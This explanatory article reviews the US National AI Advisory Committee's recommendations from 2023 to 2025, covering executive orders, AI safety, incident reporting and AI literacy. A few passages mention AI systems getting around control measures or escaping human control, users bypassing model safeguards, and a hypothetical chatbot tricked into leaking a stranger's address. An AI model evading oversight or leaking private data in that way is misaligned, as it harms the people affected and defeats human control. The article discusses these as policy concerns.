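# The US National AI Advisory Committee under Miriam Vogel: recommendations, findings and statements, 2023 to 2025

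## The advisory committee, its chair and the October 2023 executive order

The National AI Advisory Committee (NAIAC) is a panel of outside experts that advises the US president and a small White House AI office on artificial intelligence policy. It cannot make rules, and the government does not have to follow its advice. Miriam Vogel, a lawyer who runs the nonprofit EqualAI, chaired it from its first meeting in May 2022 until at least January 2025. Over that period the members published nineteen recommendations, six findings, two statements and two annual reports. According to the members, President Biden adopted much of the first annual report, published in May 2023, in his executive order on AI of 30 October 2023. President Trump revoked that order on 20 January 2025. Eight days later the committee voted on new proposals addressed to him.

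### Mandate and members

Congress provided for the committee in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, which set up a government-wide programme of AI research, training and coordination. The Commerce Department announced the committee in September 2021, according to IPWatchdog's *Commerce Department Announces National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee* (2021), but the committee dates its founding to April 2022. The department's first 27 appointees held their first meeting the following month.

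The act lists thirteen subjects for advice, which NAIAC reprinted in an appendix to its January 2025 draft report. Several concern the programme itself, such as the balance of its funding. Others are much wider, such as American competitiveness, workers who lose their jobs to AI, cooperation with allies, and who is responsible when an AI system breaks the law. The third item covers the state of the science, "including progress toward artificial general intelligence", meaning roughly AI that can match people across most intellectual work. None of the nineteen recommendations is mainly about artificial general intelligence.

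Vogel described the committee's mandate as "both narrow and broad" at a public discussion in April 2023, transcribed in Brookings' *The Future of AI* (2023). It was narrow because she read its audience strictly as the president and the White House, and broad because it covered many subjects. She also gave a more personal reason for caring about the work. AI could be a weapon as well as a tool, she said, because lines of code "can undo decades of progress and the perpetrator may not know it", a reference to discrimination. She had opened by saying that every committee member on the stage was speaking in a personal capacity.

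The commerce secretary chooses the members, but the U.S. Code requires the secretary to first consider suggestions from Congress, industry, nonprofits, scientists, and the defence and law enforcement communities. Members serve three-year terms and can serve two in a row, according to ExecutiveGov's *Commerce Department Names New National AI Advisory Committee Members* (2024), which reported that four people joined in September 2024.

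NAIAC's *Year-Two Insights Report* (2024) lists 23 members as of May 2024. Twelve worked for companies or a software trade association. They included vice chair James Manyika of Google, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and executives from Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, NVIDIA and IBM. Six were university professors or deans. Four, including Vogel, ran nonprofits, and one, Amanda Ballantyne of the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, came from organised labour.

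That balance raises a concern about conflicts of interest. In October 2023, for example, the committee urged every federal agency to give priority to buying AI, which several members' employers sell. Vogel described the members as appointed "each in our individual capacity". This partly answers the concern, but members who don't formally represent their employers can still see a problem the way their employers do. Members also appear to have differed in emphasis. Four of them used a separate section of the Year 1 report, "Committee Member Perspectives", to press for an approach built on rights, including workers' rights and participation.

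### How a draft becomes a committee paper

Working groups do most of the committee's preparation. The first five covered trustworthy AI, research and development, the workforce, competitiveness and international collaboration. The committee rearranged them in its second year, and by April 2024 the groups covered AI's future and competitiveness; work; education and awareness; international collaboration; and safety, trust and rights. A subcommittee on law enforcement, which has its own members, sends its proposals to the full committee.

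The groups invite outside experts to public panels and develop proposals, and the full committee then debates a draft in public. The Year 1 report followed this process. Members discussed the draft, which was already online, at the Commerce Department on 25 April 2023 and published the final version in May.

NAIAC's *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee Draft Agenda* (2025) illustrates how little of this belongs to the chair. For the one-hour online meeting of 28 January 2025, a designated federal officer from NIST, the standards agency that provides the committee's staff support, was to open and close the session. Vogel had a share of the five-minute welcome and five minutes of closing remarks. The fifty minutes in between were for the members to deliberate and vote.

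The chair leads discussion and speaks for the committee in public, but does not pick the members and cannot adopt a paper alone. Congress had already required the law enforcement subcommittee that, according to ExecutiveGov (2022), Vogel "officially created" at the first meeting. The commerce secretary approved its members.

The committee publishes three main kinds of paper: recommendations for government action, findings drawn from evidence, and statements of position a few lines long. In a one-page summary issued in May 2024, NAIAC reported that it had produced 18 recommendations, 6 findings and 2 statements, after 26 public sessions with more than 70 experts. The findings include explanatory guides, such as a set of questions and answers on generative AI.

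These figures match NIST's *Archived Information* (2025), which lists the papers as of 21 January 2025 and adds one recommendation from September 2024. NIST divides its list into recommendations and "non-decisional" documents. It puts the Year 1 report in the second group, even though that report contains 14 objectives and 24 proposed actions and is the basis for nearly everything the committee later claimed to have achieved.

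### Executive Order 14110 and the claim of adoption

Biden's order, number 14110, was an instruction to the executive branch. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report by Congress's audit office, puts the number of requirements it placed on federal agencies at over 100. Biden grouped them under eight principles:

- safe and secure AI
- innovation and competition
- support for workers
- equity and civil rights
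- consumer protection
- privacy and civil liberties
- the government's own use of AI
- American leadership abroad

Many of the order's instructions had deadlines. For instance, officials had 45 days to identify where the government most needed AI staff, and the federal personnel office had 180 days to write guidance on using generative AI at work. Biden discouraged agencies from banning generative AI outright and asked them to limit access according to risk. The order also led to the White House budget office's memo M-24-10 of March 2024, which set rules for agencies' use of AI.

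The committee responded within weeks with *In Support of the Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (NAIAC, 2023). Members "strongly" supported the order and were "particularly enthusiastic" that it "adopts major recommendations" from their first report. Six months later, they presented the evidence in their Year-Two report, which matched committee proposals with White House actions in nine pairs. Five of the pairs cover most of what the November statement named.

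| Year 1 report, May 2023 | Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | How close |
|---|---|---|
| A senior chief AI officer in each agency, to promote responsible innovation, manage risk and align purchasing with the agency's AI principles | A chief AI officer in each agency, to coordinate AI use, promote innovation and manage risk | Close, in the post and in most of its duties |
| An Emerging Technology Council to coordinate technology policy across government | A White House AI Council to coordinate agencies' work on AI | Partial: the same device for a narrower field |
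| Public and private adoption of the NIST AI Risk Management Framework, with a pilot in at least three agencies that report back within a year | Use of the framework by several agencies, including Homeland Security and Commerce | The same aim, without the pilot |
| Action on an existing plan for a National AI Research Resource, which would give researchers shared computing power and data | A pilot of that resource | Close, but the plan came from another body |
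| Immigration reform, against a background of capped work visas and per-country limits on green cards | A review of visa routes for AI experts and start-up founders, with such policy changes as the homeland security secretary finds necessary | Partial: the caps stay |

All five proposals predate the order by about five months, so they may have influenced it. But other people were proposing the same things, so the similarity is weak evidence that the committee had an effect. The research resource (NAIRR) is the clearest example. Congress had created a separate task force in the 2020 act to plan it, and the committee asked the government to carry out that task force's plan. The order describes the pilot as "consistent with past recommendations of the NAIRR Task Force", and the passage that the committee quotes does not credit NAIAC.

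The case is stronger for the chief AI officers, because the job descriptions overlap so much. But anyone who wanted one official to answer for AI in each agency would probably list similar duties.

The other four pairs match less closely. The committee had asked for a Digital Service Academy, a degree-granting university to train civil servants in technology, and it paired this with an instruction to identify hiring needs and faster ways to hire. It had also asked for a Multilateral AI Research Institute, which a Stanford University institute had proposed in May 2022, and paired this with a general commitment to international leadership. The members were still asking for the research institute in January 2025. The committee paired a proposed international coalition on AI for climate and sustainability with a set of Energy Department partnerships. The ninth pair is based on the "perspectives"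 of the four members, not on committee advice.

Testimony from the people who drafted the order, or a citation in its text, would help show that the committee influenced it. Biden mentioned no adviser in the order's statement of principles or in the section that set up the White House council. The closest thing to outside evidence is NAIAC's statement in the Year-Two report that its work had been "cited as a foundation" for a Senate bill, the Future of AI Innovation Act, but this is second-hand and concerns Congress. The Year 1 report probably lent some support to ideas already in circulation, since White House officials came to the committee's first meeting and were the report's intended readers. "Corresponds", which the Year-Two report also uses, fits this evidence better than "adopts".

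Six of the nineteen recommendations came before the order, one in August 2023 on emerging economies and five in October, when the committee's only listed public meeting was on the 19th. The remaining thirteen appeared between November 2023 and September 2024, but most continue the committee's own work on subjects such as AI literacy, science and policing rather than reply to the order. The November statement responds to it directly. In December 2023 the committee recommended an AI Safety Institute within NIST, a month after the institute was created, but later marked the recommendation as "now" implemented. Only the January 2025 draft report dates from after the order was revoked.

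Trump revoked Order 14110 with Order 14148, and the budget office replaced M-24-10 in April 2025. Some of the matched proposals outlived the order. GAO found that agencies still had to have a chief AI officer as of July 2025. The National Science Foundation announced an operations centre to extend the research resource pilot, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). But the White House AI Council is missing from GAO's list of ten bodies that oversee or advise on federal AI. Two administrations with opposed views of the order kept the chief AI officers and the research resource, which suggests that both ideas had wide backing. This makes the committee's contribution even harder to isolate.

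### The draft report for President Trump

The committee prepared its next paper for a reader who had just cancelled the policy it had praised. Members voted in favour of the report on 28 January 2025, as FedScoop's *Presidential AI advisers sign off on 10 priority recommendations for Trump* recorded. The text runs to twenty pages and covers ten areas, with these main proposals:

- Workforce: a summit of federal, state and local governments within a year, and simpler help for workers whom AI displaces.
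- Awareness and literacy: a national campaign on the basics of AI.
- Education: a version of NIST's risk framework for schools, and "hackathons" to build teaching tools.
- Science: a funding strategy across the research agencies.
- Health: a subcommittee on the use of linked health records, and a revived task force on health technology and administrative costs.
- Government: a fully staffed National AI Initiative Office, and a shared system for testing AI models before agencies use them.
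- Small business and nonprofits: a task force under the Small Business Administration, with a plan by September 2025.
- Governance: more money for NIST and the AI Safety Institute, and work towards international alignment.
- AI for the American people: a list of public priorities, for announcement at the Paris summit in February 2025.
- Law enforcement: a White House task force on scams, stalking and other AI-assisted threats to individuals.

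The members tied these proposals to Trump's own record, citing in footnotes his 2019 and 2020 orders on American leadership in AI, federal hiring and trustworthy AI in government. They wrote that the recommendations aligned with "the administration's stated AI priorities". They did not name Order 14110, but much of the substance carried over. They repeated proposals from the Year 1 report and asked for continued work on AI ethics guidelines that would build partly on the Biden White House's AI Bill of Rights.

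NAIAC made a mistake in one of its appeals to Trump's record, writing on the document's first page that he signed the committee's founding act on 20 December 2019. The U.S. Code's *National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* chapter dates the act to 1 January 2021, as part of that year's defence authorisation act. Trump vetoed the defence bill in December 2020, for reasons unconnected with AI, and Congress overrode the veto on New Year's Day. The error may come from the previous year's defence act, which he signed on 20 December 2019. FedScoop also credited him with signing the committee's founding act, but in 2020.

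Vogel's remarks at the meeting were conciliatory. She commended the administration for taking up AI so early in the term and said many of its new staff had been involved with the committee "since its inception". She said the proposals were "intended to be the start of a dialog". The reporter, Matt Bracken, was less sure how they would be received, and noticed that the link to members' biographies on the committee's web page now led to the White House site.

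### The committee since January 2025

The committee still exists in law, and GAO included it among the ten oversight and advisory bodies in September 2025. But NIST wrote on its *National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee (NAIAC)* page, updated on 22 July 2026, that no meetings were scheduled, and neither NIST nor GAO mentions a meeting after January 2025. NIST no longer published the members' names and asked anyone who wanted the list to send an email. It was still taking nominations, and said members might have to advise on topics in the AI Action Plan that the Trump White House issued in July 2025. The original members' three-year terms would have run out around April 2025 unless the commerce secretary renewed them, while the four members who joined in September 2024 had terms running to 2027.

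Vogel no longer chairs the committee. She "formerly served as Chair", according to D.C. Bar's 2025 speaker biography, *Miriam Vogel*, and ASU+GSV Summit's *Miriam Vogel* also describes the role in the past tense. Neither gives an end date or names a successor.

Trump has turned to other advisers. In March 2026 he named Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Larry Ellison of Oracle and Jensen Huang of NVIDIA to the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an older body that would advise on AI policy, Reuters (2026) reported. In October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). Congress may also revise the advisory committee's mandate. The House Science Committee said in January 2026 that it would consider reauthorising the 2020 act, whose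 AI programme otherwise ends in January 2031.

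## What the committee said about generative AI, safety and existential risk

The committee took no position on how likely AI is to destroy humanity. Its members discussed the subject in several papers between October 2023 and May 2024, and mainly worried that attention to it would distract the government from harms AI was already causing. They also asked for tests of widely available AI models, a team to respond to AI incidents, a system for reporting harm, and more money for the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST set up in November 2023 to evaluate AI models and systems.

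### The statement on existential risk

An existential risk from AI is a risk that it causes human extinction or a permanent loss on a similar scale. NAIAC's *On AI and Existential Risk*, published in October 2023, is two sentences long. The members wrote that arguments about such risks "should not detract from the necessity of addressing existing risks of AI" or "crowd out the consideration of opportunities that benefit society".

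Both sentences concern attention, and neither gives a probability. Someone could sign the statement whether they put the chance of an AI catastrophe at one in a thousand or one in three. In another October paper, *Generative AI Away from the Frontier* (2023), NAIAC explicitly declined to say how likely an AI system was to threaten humanity by itself.

The statement is still one-sided. The members did not also warn against letting present risks and opportunities crowd out work on existential risk, and they gave no example of the crowding out that worried them.

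It's unclear how united the committee's members were. The web page that NAIAC kept until January 2025 linked to minutes only for a three-day meeting in July 2024, and NIST asks anyone who wants other minutes to email. Neither the statement nor those pages include a vote count or dissent.

### The findings on future risks

The committee had heard from people who take existential risk seriously. On 3 August 2023 it held a hearing with the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Francesca Rossi of IBM. Its working group on AI futures drew on the hearing for NAIAC's *The Potential Future Risks of AI* (2023), published in the same month as the statement.

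The members distinguished near-term risks, which had already appeared, from long-term ones. Near-term risks included discrimination, invasive surveillance and job losses. Long-term risks included concentrated power, autonomous weapons and "superintelligent AI acting in ways misaligned with human values". The members also warned that increasingly sophisticated systems might get around the measures meant to control them. They noted that experts disagreed about the types of risk, the timing of the long-term ones, how likely they were and whether any of them was existential.

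Some remedies in the findings are much tougher than what the committee itself recommended that month. They include licences for certain AI systems, checks by outside parties, "kill switches", and classified research on accidental loss of control. But the members presented these as suggestions from experts, and the committee listed the findings among its "non-decisional" papers.

The evidence is also uneven. The members cited a Forbes Advisor list of AI statistics to support the concern that AI could act in ways its developers don't fully understand. Bengio and Russell had both testified to a Senate subcommittee a week before the hearing, but the members cited that testimony only for remedies.

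### The Center for AI Policy's case

The committee received a more urgent warning on 18 October 2023, the day before its public meeting, from Larsen (2023), who directed the advocacy group Center for AI Policy and wrote on its behalf. In its introduction to the published comment, *NAIAC Public Comment* (Center for AI Policy, 2023), the group pointed to the committee's duty to advise on progress towards artificial general intelligence.

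Larsen began with computing power. Developers had been multiplying the amount they used to train advanced AI by about 4.2 each year, which compounds to roughly 1,300 times in five years. Large training runs cost $100 million, and some companies planned to spend $1 billion on a run in 2024. AI was also starting to automate parts of AI research, so each advance could speed up the next and produce huge leaps within months.

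Larsen then argued that nobody knew how to make a smarter-than-human system reliably pursue its designers' aims, and quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying much the same. He added that even a system that obeyed its users could help them develop biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. He saw a "significant chance" that AI would seriously threaten national security within three to ten years.

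This argument does not depend on an exact date. Larsen accepted that earlier forecasts had been wrong in both directions, and claimed only that it was unwise to be very confident that smarter-than-human AI was far away. If that is right, the committee's contrast between existing and existential risks is less useful than it looks, because a danger that might be three years off needs laws and technical work now. A government can withdraw a discriminatory hiring tool after it has done harm, but it might not get a second chance if a system escapes human control.

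Larsen wanted companies to obtain a licence before developing or deploying a new frontier model (one at the leading edge of the field). He also proposed a registry of advanced AI chips and a federal regulator with the power to pause dangerous projects in an emergency. He argued that voluntary standards would fail because some companies would not adopt them and all had a financial incentive to keep building larger models.

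The weakest step is the extrapolation from more computing power to smarter-than-human AI. Altman's remark shows that a well-informed person was worried, but not that the worry was correct. Larsen's point about voluntary standards is harder to dismiss. The committee partly agreed with it and that month described existing safety efforts as "piecemeal", but it proposed only a new technical team with no power to license or stop a project.

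### Generative AI behind the frontier

Most of the committee's work on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, dealt with nearer-term problems. In August 2023 it published answers to frequently asked questions about generative AI and foundation models, the large general-purpose models that developers adapt to many tasks. It described the paper as a concise overview of capabilities, uses, risks and existing safeguards.

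*Generative AI Away from the Frontier* addressed a gap in the voluntary safety commitments that leading AI companies made to the White House in July 2023. Several companies had limited their commitments to models more powerful than the current frontier, which left out the older and smaller models that people could already use. This was a good point, since a model doesn't become less capable when a more powerful one is released.

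The members saw three main dangers. People could use these models to obtain private information, to produce harmful content in bulk, or to learn how to make something harmful, such as a chemical weapon. It was largely unknown how serious these dangers were, and NAIAC proposed different ways of finding out, depending on who controls the model.

Under constrained access, a company keeps the model and decides how outsiders can use it. The company may already have tested for risks, but it usually doesn't share the results. The committee wanted the government to encourage such companies to extend their voluntary commitments to models less advanced than those at the frontier. These commitments include independent testing and sharing information about risks.

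When access to a model is unconstrained, as with Meta's LLaMa-2, anyone can download and alter it. Testers have no fixed version to assess, because users can remove the safeguards. Companies employ most of the people experienced in this testing but face legal and technical obstacles to working with open-source models. Universities and civil society groups can work with these models more easily but have less experience. The committee therefore wanted NIST to bring these groups together and build shared test environments and methods.

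If a test finds a problem, a company can fix or withdraw a model it controls, but nobody can recall every copy of a model that people have downloaded. The committee did not pursue this difference. It proposed ways to learn about the risks of open models but no way to reduce them, and it stressed that any discussion should weigh the benefits of open access for small companies and individuals.

### Responding to incidents

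Testing before release will miss some problems, so the committee also made two proposals for dealing with harm afterwards. The first, in NAIAC's *Creating Institutional Structures to Support Safer AI Systems* (2023), was an AI Lead Rapid Response Team, which the Commerce Department would lead with support from agencies such as the Defense Department. The team would keep an up-to-date list of AI risks and incidents, help developers test their systems, spread good practice and train federal staff. It would cover issues ranging from deepfake videos and leaks of user data to financial instability and classified work on chemical and biological threats.

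The committee modelled the new team on the Computer Emergency Response Team, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, created in the 1980s to handle threats to the early internet. DARPA put that team in the Software Engineering Institute, a federally funded research centre, and the team had basic capabilities within months. NAIAC wanted to use an existing centre again, partly because companies could share secrets with it. This would save time, but it favoured a small group of institutions. The Software Engineering Institute belongs to Carnegie Mellon University, where committee member Ramayya Krishnan was a professor. The committee did not name a host for the new team.

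The second proposal, in November 2023, was to pilot adverse event reporting. The pilot would let developers, users and "deployers" (organisations that put an AI system to use) report harm that occurred after the system's release.

Suppose a shop runs a chatbot built on another company's model, and a customer finds that an oddly worded question makes it reveal a stranger's home address. Without a reporting system, she might complain to the shop, which could block that question and tell nobody else. Under the pilot, the customer, the shop or the developer could report the leak to the government. If a clinic using the same model reported something similar, officials would have reason to suspect the model rather than the shop's settings. The proposed response team could then record the weakness, test the model, recommend a fix and warn others. But if people had downloaded copies of the model,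 the team could not make them all install the fix.

The shop might also prefer not to report the leak, because a report could help someone sue it. The policy analyst Adam Thierer raised the risk of litigation in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support*, and argued for collecting only critical incidents that involve specific capabilities. A representative of the Future Society, a nonprofit, replied that taking part would reduce the legal risk, since a company could show that it had learned from incidents and acted reasonably. That would help the shop only if it also fixed the leak.

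Other systems offer ways around the problem. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot describes filing a report with NASA's aviation safety system after misunderstanding a radio call and briefly entering controlled airspace without clearance. The pilot argues that people disclose mistakes when they trust the system, but that confidential reports must still produce public lessons. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, favours a mix of mandatory, voluntary and citizen reports. In the shop example, the citizen report would probably matter most, because the customer has no reason to hide the leak.

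The committee's proposal has had some influence on later research. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) cites it on the use of reports to reveal new risks. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) argues that the government could build a reporting system in stages, without a large new agency. Committee member Daniel Ho was a senior fellow at Stanford HAI, so that support is not entirely independent.

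The committee did not mark either proposal as implemented in its May 2024 report. Narrower efforts have followed under Trump. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD*, NIST is exploring guidance on AI incidents, as Trump's AI Action Plan requires. Wiley also describes a proposed system through which Defense Department staff and contractors would report incidents, including some in which an AI system could foreseeably have caused harm but did not.

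### The May 2024 safety paper

The committee discussed safety most fully in *AI Safety* (2024), after hearing from fifteen experts on 5 March that year. The paper records that a quorum approved it but gives no vote count. The committee wanted the US AI Safety Institute to treat safety as a broad field, covering near-term and long-term risks, simple and advanced systems, and technical failures and effects on society.

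Committee members called AI safety "sociotechnical", meaning that it depends on the people and organisations around a technology as well as the technology itself. A self-driving car that fails to recognise people with darker skin as pedestrians has a technical fault. A language model that writes a convincing phishing email may be working as designed, and the harm comes from the person using it. The members compared AI with Chernobyl and the Quebec Bridge collapse of 1907, where bureaucracy and organisation contributed to disaster.

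Their next premise was that the evidence is limited. They cited a Georgetown University group, which found that safety research made up only 2% of AI research worldwide. Researchers had not agreed on best practice even for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave. The 2% figure depends on what counts as safety research, and it would probably be higher under the committee's own broad definition, which includes bias and the social effects of AI.

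The members also found that existing tests were too narrow. They cited a 2023 review by Laura Weidinger and colleagues in which 86% of evaluations of generative AI tested what a system could do, and few covered how people use it or how it affects society. This supports their request for more money to study those subjects, but it does not show how a small institute should divide its time.

The argument is most open to challenge on this point, because an institute that tries to cover everything could do too little on severe risks, such as AI that helps someone make a biological weapon. Few other public bodies can test for these risks, which requires specialist staff and sometimes classified information. Other agencies already enforce the law on discrimination and consumer protection.

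The committee's premises are good reasons for using a wide range of methods, even on catastrophic risks. Testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge is not enough to judge the risk of a weapon, because that risk also depends on whether a real person can follow the model's instructions and get the materials. The severe accident at Chernobyl also had important organisational causes. The premises are weaker reasons for giving one institute a wide range of subjects, and the committee did not say which subjects should come first if an institute could not afford them all.

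The paper was more even-handed than the October 2023 statement, since it warned against focusing too much on "any one dimension of risk". But it also called the evidence for AI's potentially catastrophic risks "for now, largely speculative", relying on two of the fifteen experts, Arvind Narayanan and Suresh Venkatasubramanian.

That description fits the catastrophes better than the abilities that could lead to them. Larsen had already pointed to early signs that AI could help people develop biological, chemical and cyber weapons. In its findings on future risks, NAIAC itself had mentioned "substantial evidence" that malicious users could get past the safeguards on foundation models. Both points concern systems that already existed, though neither shows that a catastrophe is likely.

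A shortage of evidence is also hard to interpret. The members said that few researchers study safety and that their methods are immature, so we would expect little evidence whether the danger was large or small. Larsen's window of three to ten years opened only in October 2026, so it is too early to judge his forecast.

### The US AI Safety Institute

American officials announced the institute at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023. The next day NIST (2023) sought members for a consortium to help it develop ways to evaluate AI systems.

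The committee made its recommendation a month later, in *Implementation of the NIST AI Safety Institute* (2023). The institute already existed, so the members focused on what it needed. They asked for enough money to hire full-time researchers, buy computing power and conduct original research, and cited the UK's initial £100 million for its own institute as a comparison. They welcomed the consortium's voluntary work but did not want the institute to depend on it for sensitive tasks. This was sensible, because the consortium came to include major AI companies whose models the institute would evaluate.

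The committee's claim in May 2024 that the White House had implemented this recommendation was generous, because the funding the members had asked for had not arrived. Congress provided $10 million for the 2024 fiscal year, according to Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*. This was less than a tenth of the UK's initial sum, although the UK's sum was not a one-year budget.

The institute did get access to leading companies. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 and tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet jointly with its British counterpart, according to the online reference page *US AI Safety Institute*.

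In the governance chapter of its January 2025 draft for Trump, the committee again asked for a "significant increase" in the institute's budget from about $10 million, without proposing a figure. It contrasted the budget with roughly $290 billion of venture capital investment in AI over five years. The comparison is not very informative, because investors were paying to build companies and the institute only had to test models. The earlier comparison with the UK was more useful.

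The members also changed their emphasis for the new president. They argued that AI would struggle in the market if investors and customers did not trust it, and presented safety research as a way to strengthen American leadership. They wanted other countries to adopt NIST's risk framework as a common language for AI risk, and repeated their call for an international research institute. They also proposed a network to help poorer regions develop AI skills and a global network of response teams modelled on their 2023 proposal.

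In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Commerce Department said the center would be industry's main point of contact in government for testing AI, develop voluntary standards, and focus its security evaluations on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. This role is narrower than the one the committee recommended in May 2024 and leaves little room for studying AI's wider effects on society.

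## AI literacy and the proposed national campaign

In November 2023 the committee proposed a national campaign to teach Americans the basics of AI. The members thought people feared AI partly because they did not understand it. The survey evidence for that view is weak, and later research found that people who know less about AI are often more willing to use it. A better reason for the campaign is that people need to understand systems that affect their jobs, money and privacy. President Trump has since backed AI education for students and workers, but the idea could easily have come from elsewhere.

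### What the committee meant by AI literacy

NAIAC's *Enhancing AI Literacy for the United States of America* (2023) defines AI literacy as a "basic understanding of the benefits, risks and opportunities of AI" and of its effect on daily life. This includes being able to recognise when a product uses AI, but it does not require the ability to build an AI system, so it differs from technical training.

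The members also distinguished AI literacy from digital literacy, which they associated with basic internet use and with tools made by the companies that sponsor the training. Someone who can fill in a job application online has some digital literacy. If she also knows that software may rank her application, and that the ranking could be biased, she has some AI literacy.

In 2020, the researchers Duri Long and Brian Magerko had proposed a more demanding definition of AI literacy, as a set of competencies that let people evaluate AI critically, work with it and use it as a tool. A short quiz can check whether people know that chatbots make mistakes, but only a practical test can check whether they can spot one. The committee quoted this definition but chose a simpler one, although it wanted the campaign to teach skills as well as awareness.

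It is unclear whether the paper was a formal recommendation. The members titled it "Recommendations" and made four, but added a disclaimer that it "does not offer formal recommendations" or represent the full committee's views. NAIAC still counted it as a recommendation in the Year-Two report, as did NIST in its list of the committee's papers. The disclaimer may be left over from an earlier draft, since the committee's paper on later-life careers from the same month doesn't have one. In any case, the members voted for a national literacy campaign in January 2025 as part of their draft report for Trump.

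### The campaign plan

Federal agencies, companies and nonprofits would run the campaign together, and local groups would adapt it to their communities. The committee members gave priority to students, the workforce, underrepresented communities and adults whose jobs AI was most likely to displace. These groups include most American adults, so the list gives little guidance on where to start.

A central website and app would list existing courses and materials. About a fifth of American households had no internet at home, so the members also wanted to reach people offline, through public libraries, museums, broadcasters, and groups that work with veterans and disabled people.

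The members wanted the government to help states add AI literacy to school and college courses. It would also work with bodies such as the American Medical Association and the American Bar Association to include the subject in licensing and continuing education. Unions would ask for AI literacy training when they negotiated contracts. Unlike a website, these last two measures would reach people who would never look for a course.

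The funding proposals are weaker. The committee suggested an AI Literacy Fund modelled on the Universal Service Fund, which subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools and libraries. Telecoms companies must pay into that fund, but contributions to the new one from companies that develop or use AI would be voluntary. As an alternative, the committee suggested that the government ask Congress to raise the money, but did not say how much or from whom.

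The committee also asked agencies to "reclassify" existing grants so that nonprofits could spend them on AI literacy. Unless Congress added money, this would leave less for the grants' existing purposes. Some members' organisations might have benefited. Susan Gonzales, for example, ran AIandYou, a nonprofit that teaches marginalised communities about AI.

The committee asked companies to fund programmes that were not about their own products, a sensible safeguard against turning lessons into advertising. But it set no budget, deadline or target for the campaign, so it would have been hard to tell whether the campaign had worked.

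### Second-chance skills and later-life careers

The committee made two related proposals for people who struggle to find good jobs. In October 2023 it called for a "moonshot", or ambitious national project, to help adults who need a second chance to gain skills. According to NAIAC's summary, generative AI appeared to improve the work of average performers in tasks such as writing, and might close the gap between them and the best. More employers were hiring for skills, and workers could build qualifications through short courses.

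This is a hopeful reading of the evidence. If AI lets an average writer produce much better work, employers might hire people they would once have rejected, but they might also need fewer writers.

A month later, NAIAC's *National Campaign on Lifelong AI Career Success* (2023) proposed help for older workers, veterans, military spouses and people returning to work after caring for relatives. The government would challenge the belief that such people can't succeed in high-tech jobs, tell them about training, and get employers to make "measurable commitments" on hiring, mentoring and training. Those commitments would make this campaign easier to judge than the literacy one. But the paper's evidence covers long-standing barriers to work, such as age prejudice and the loss of earnings after military service, and not how AI changes them.

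### Does ignorance cause fear?

The committee began its argument for the literacy campaign by pointing to rising public concern. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* reports that 52% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI in August 2023, up from 38% in December 2022.

The members then argued that people knew little about AI, writing that only 30% could correctly identify its common uses. The figure comes from *Public Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in Everyday Activities* (Kennedy, Tyson and Saks, 2023), a survey of 11,004 adults with six multiple-choice questions. For one question, respondents had to pick the device that used AI from a fitness tracker (the correct answer), a thermometer, a home COVID-19 test and a pulse oximeter.

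The 30% were those who answered all six questions correctly. The average score was 3.7 out of six, and more than half of adults got each question right. The committee left this out, which made the public look less informed than it was. The survey also measured only whether people could recognise AI, not whether they understood its benefits and risks, which is the main part of the committee's definition of AI literacy.

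The members were especially worried about unequal awareness. They reported high awareness, meaning a perfect score, among 15% of Black, 23% of Hispanic, 34% of White and 40% of Asian Americans. (Pew's chart gives 14% for Black adults, and its Asian figure covers only English speakers.) The gaps by education and income were wider. Kennedy and colleagues found high awareness among 53% of people with a postgraduate degree but 14% of those who had not studied beyond high school, and among 52% of upper-income but 15% of lower-income adults. These figures are a good reason not to rely on people finding a course by themselves, but they do not show how much of the racial gap comes from differences in schooling and income.

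The committee wrote that a lack of AI literacy "may be one cause" of the growing concern about AI. The December 2022 survey provides some support for this, as 42% of people with low awareness of AI were mainly concerned, compared with 31% of people with high awareness. But even among people with high awareness, more were mainly concerned than mainly excited.

Ignorance is also a poor explanation for the change over time, because concern about AI rose as awareness grew. Between December 2022 and August 2023, the share of adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by seven points, to 33%. Pew Research Center found that the share of this group who were mainly concerned rose from 31% to 47%, whereas we would expect them to stay fairly calm if ignorance were driving the rise. The committee could still be partly right, since hearing a lot about AI is not the same as understanding it.

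Some fear is also reasonable. The committee cited estimates that 30% of jobs could be at risk of automation by the mid-2030s, and a worker who learns this in a literacy class may become more worried. The committee also quoted the psychologist Leslie Hammer, who said that workers suffer less distress when they get information about AI and have a say in how it changes their work. Of these, the campaign would have provided only the information.

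### Literacy and willingness to use AI

The committee also wrote, without citing a study at that point, that people who understand AI better tend to have a more positive attitude to it. The best later test is *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity* (Tully, Longoni and Appel, 2025). The researchers first asked four groups whether people who know more about AI would want to use it more, and between 64% and 74% of each group said yes. Across seven studies, the researchers mostly found that people who knew less about AI wanted to use it more.

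In one study, 234 undergraduates took a 25-question test on AI and saw an example of a chatbot's writing. They then rated how much they would use such a tool for four assignments, from not at all to handing in its work unchanged. Students with lower scores were more willing to use it. In another study, with 401 online participants, those who scored lower on a test based on Long and Magerko's competencies reported using AI more often over the previous six months.

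Tully and colleagues think people who know less about AI are more likely to see it as magical and feel awe at it. For example, a love poem written by a program is more impressive if you don't know how the program wrote it. This fits their finding that the pattern reversed for tasks that don't seem to need human qualities such as emotion or a sense of humour. For those tasks, people who knew more about AI were keener to use it.

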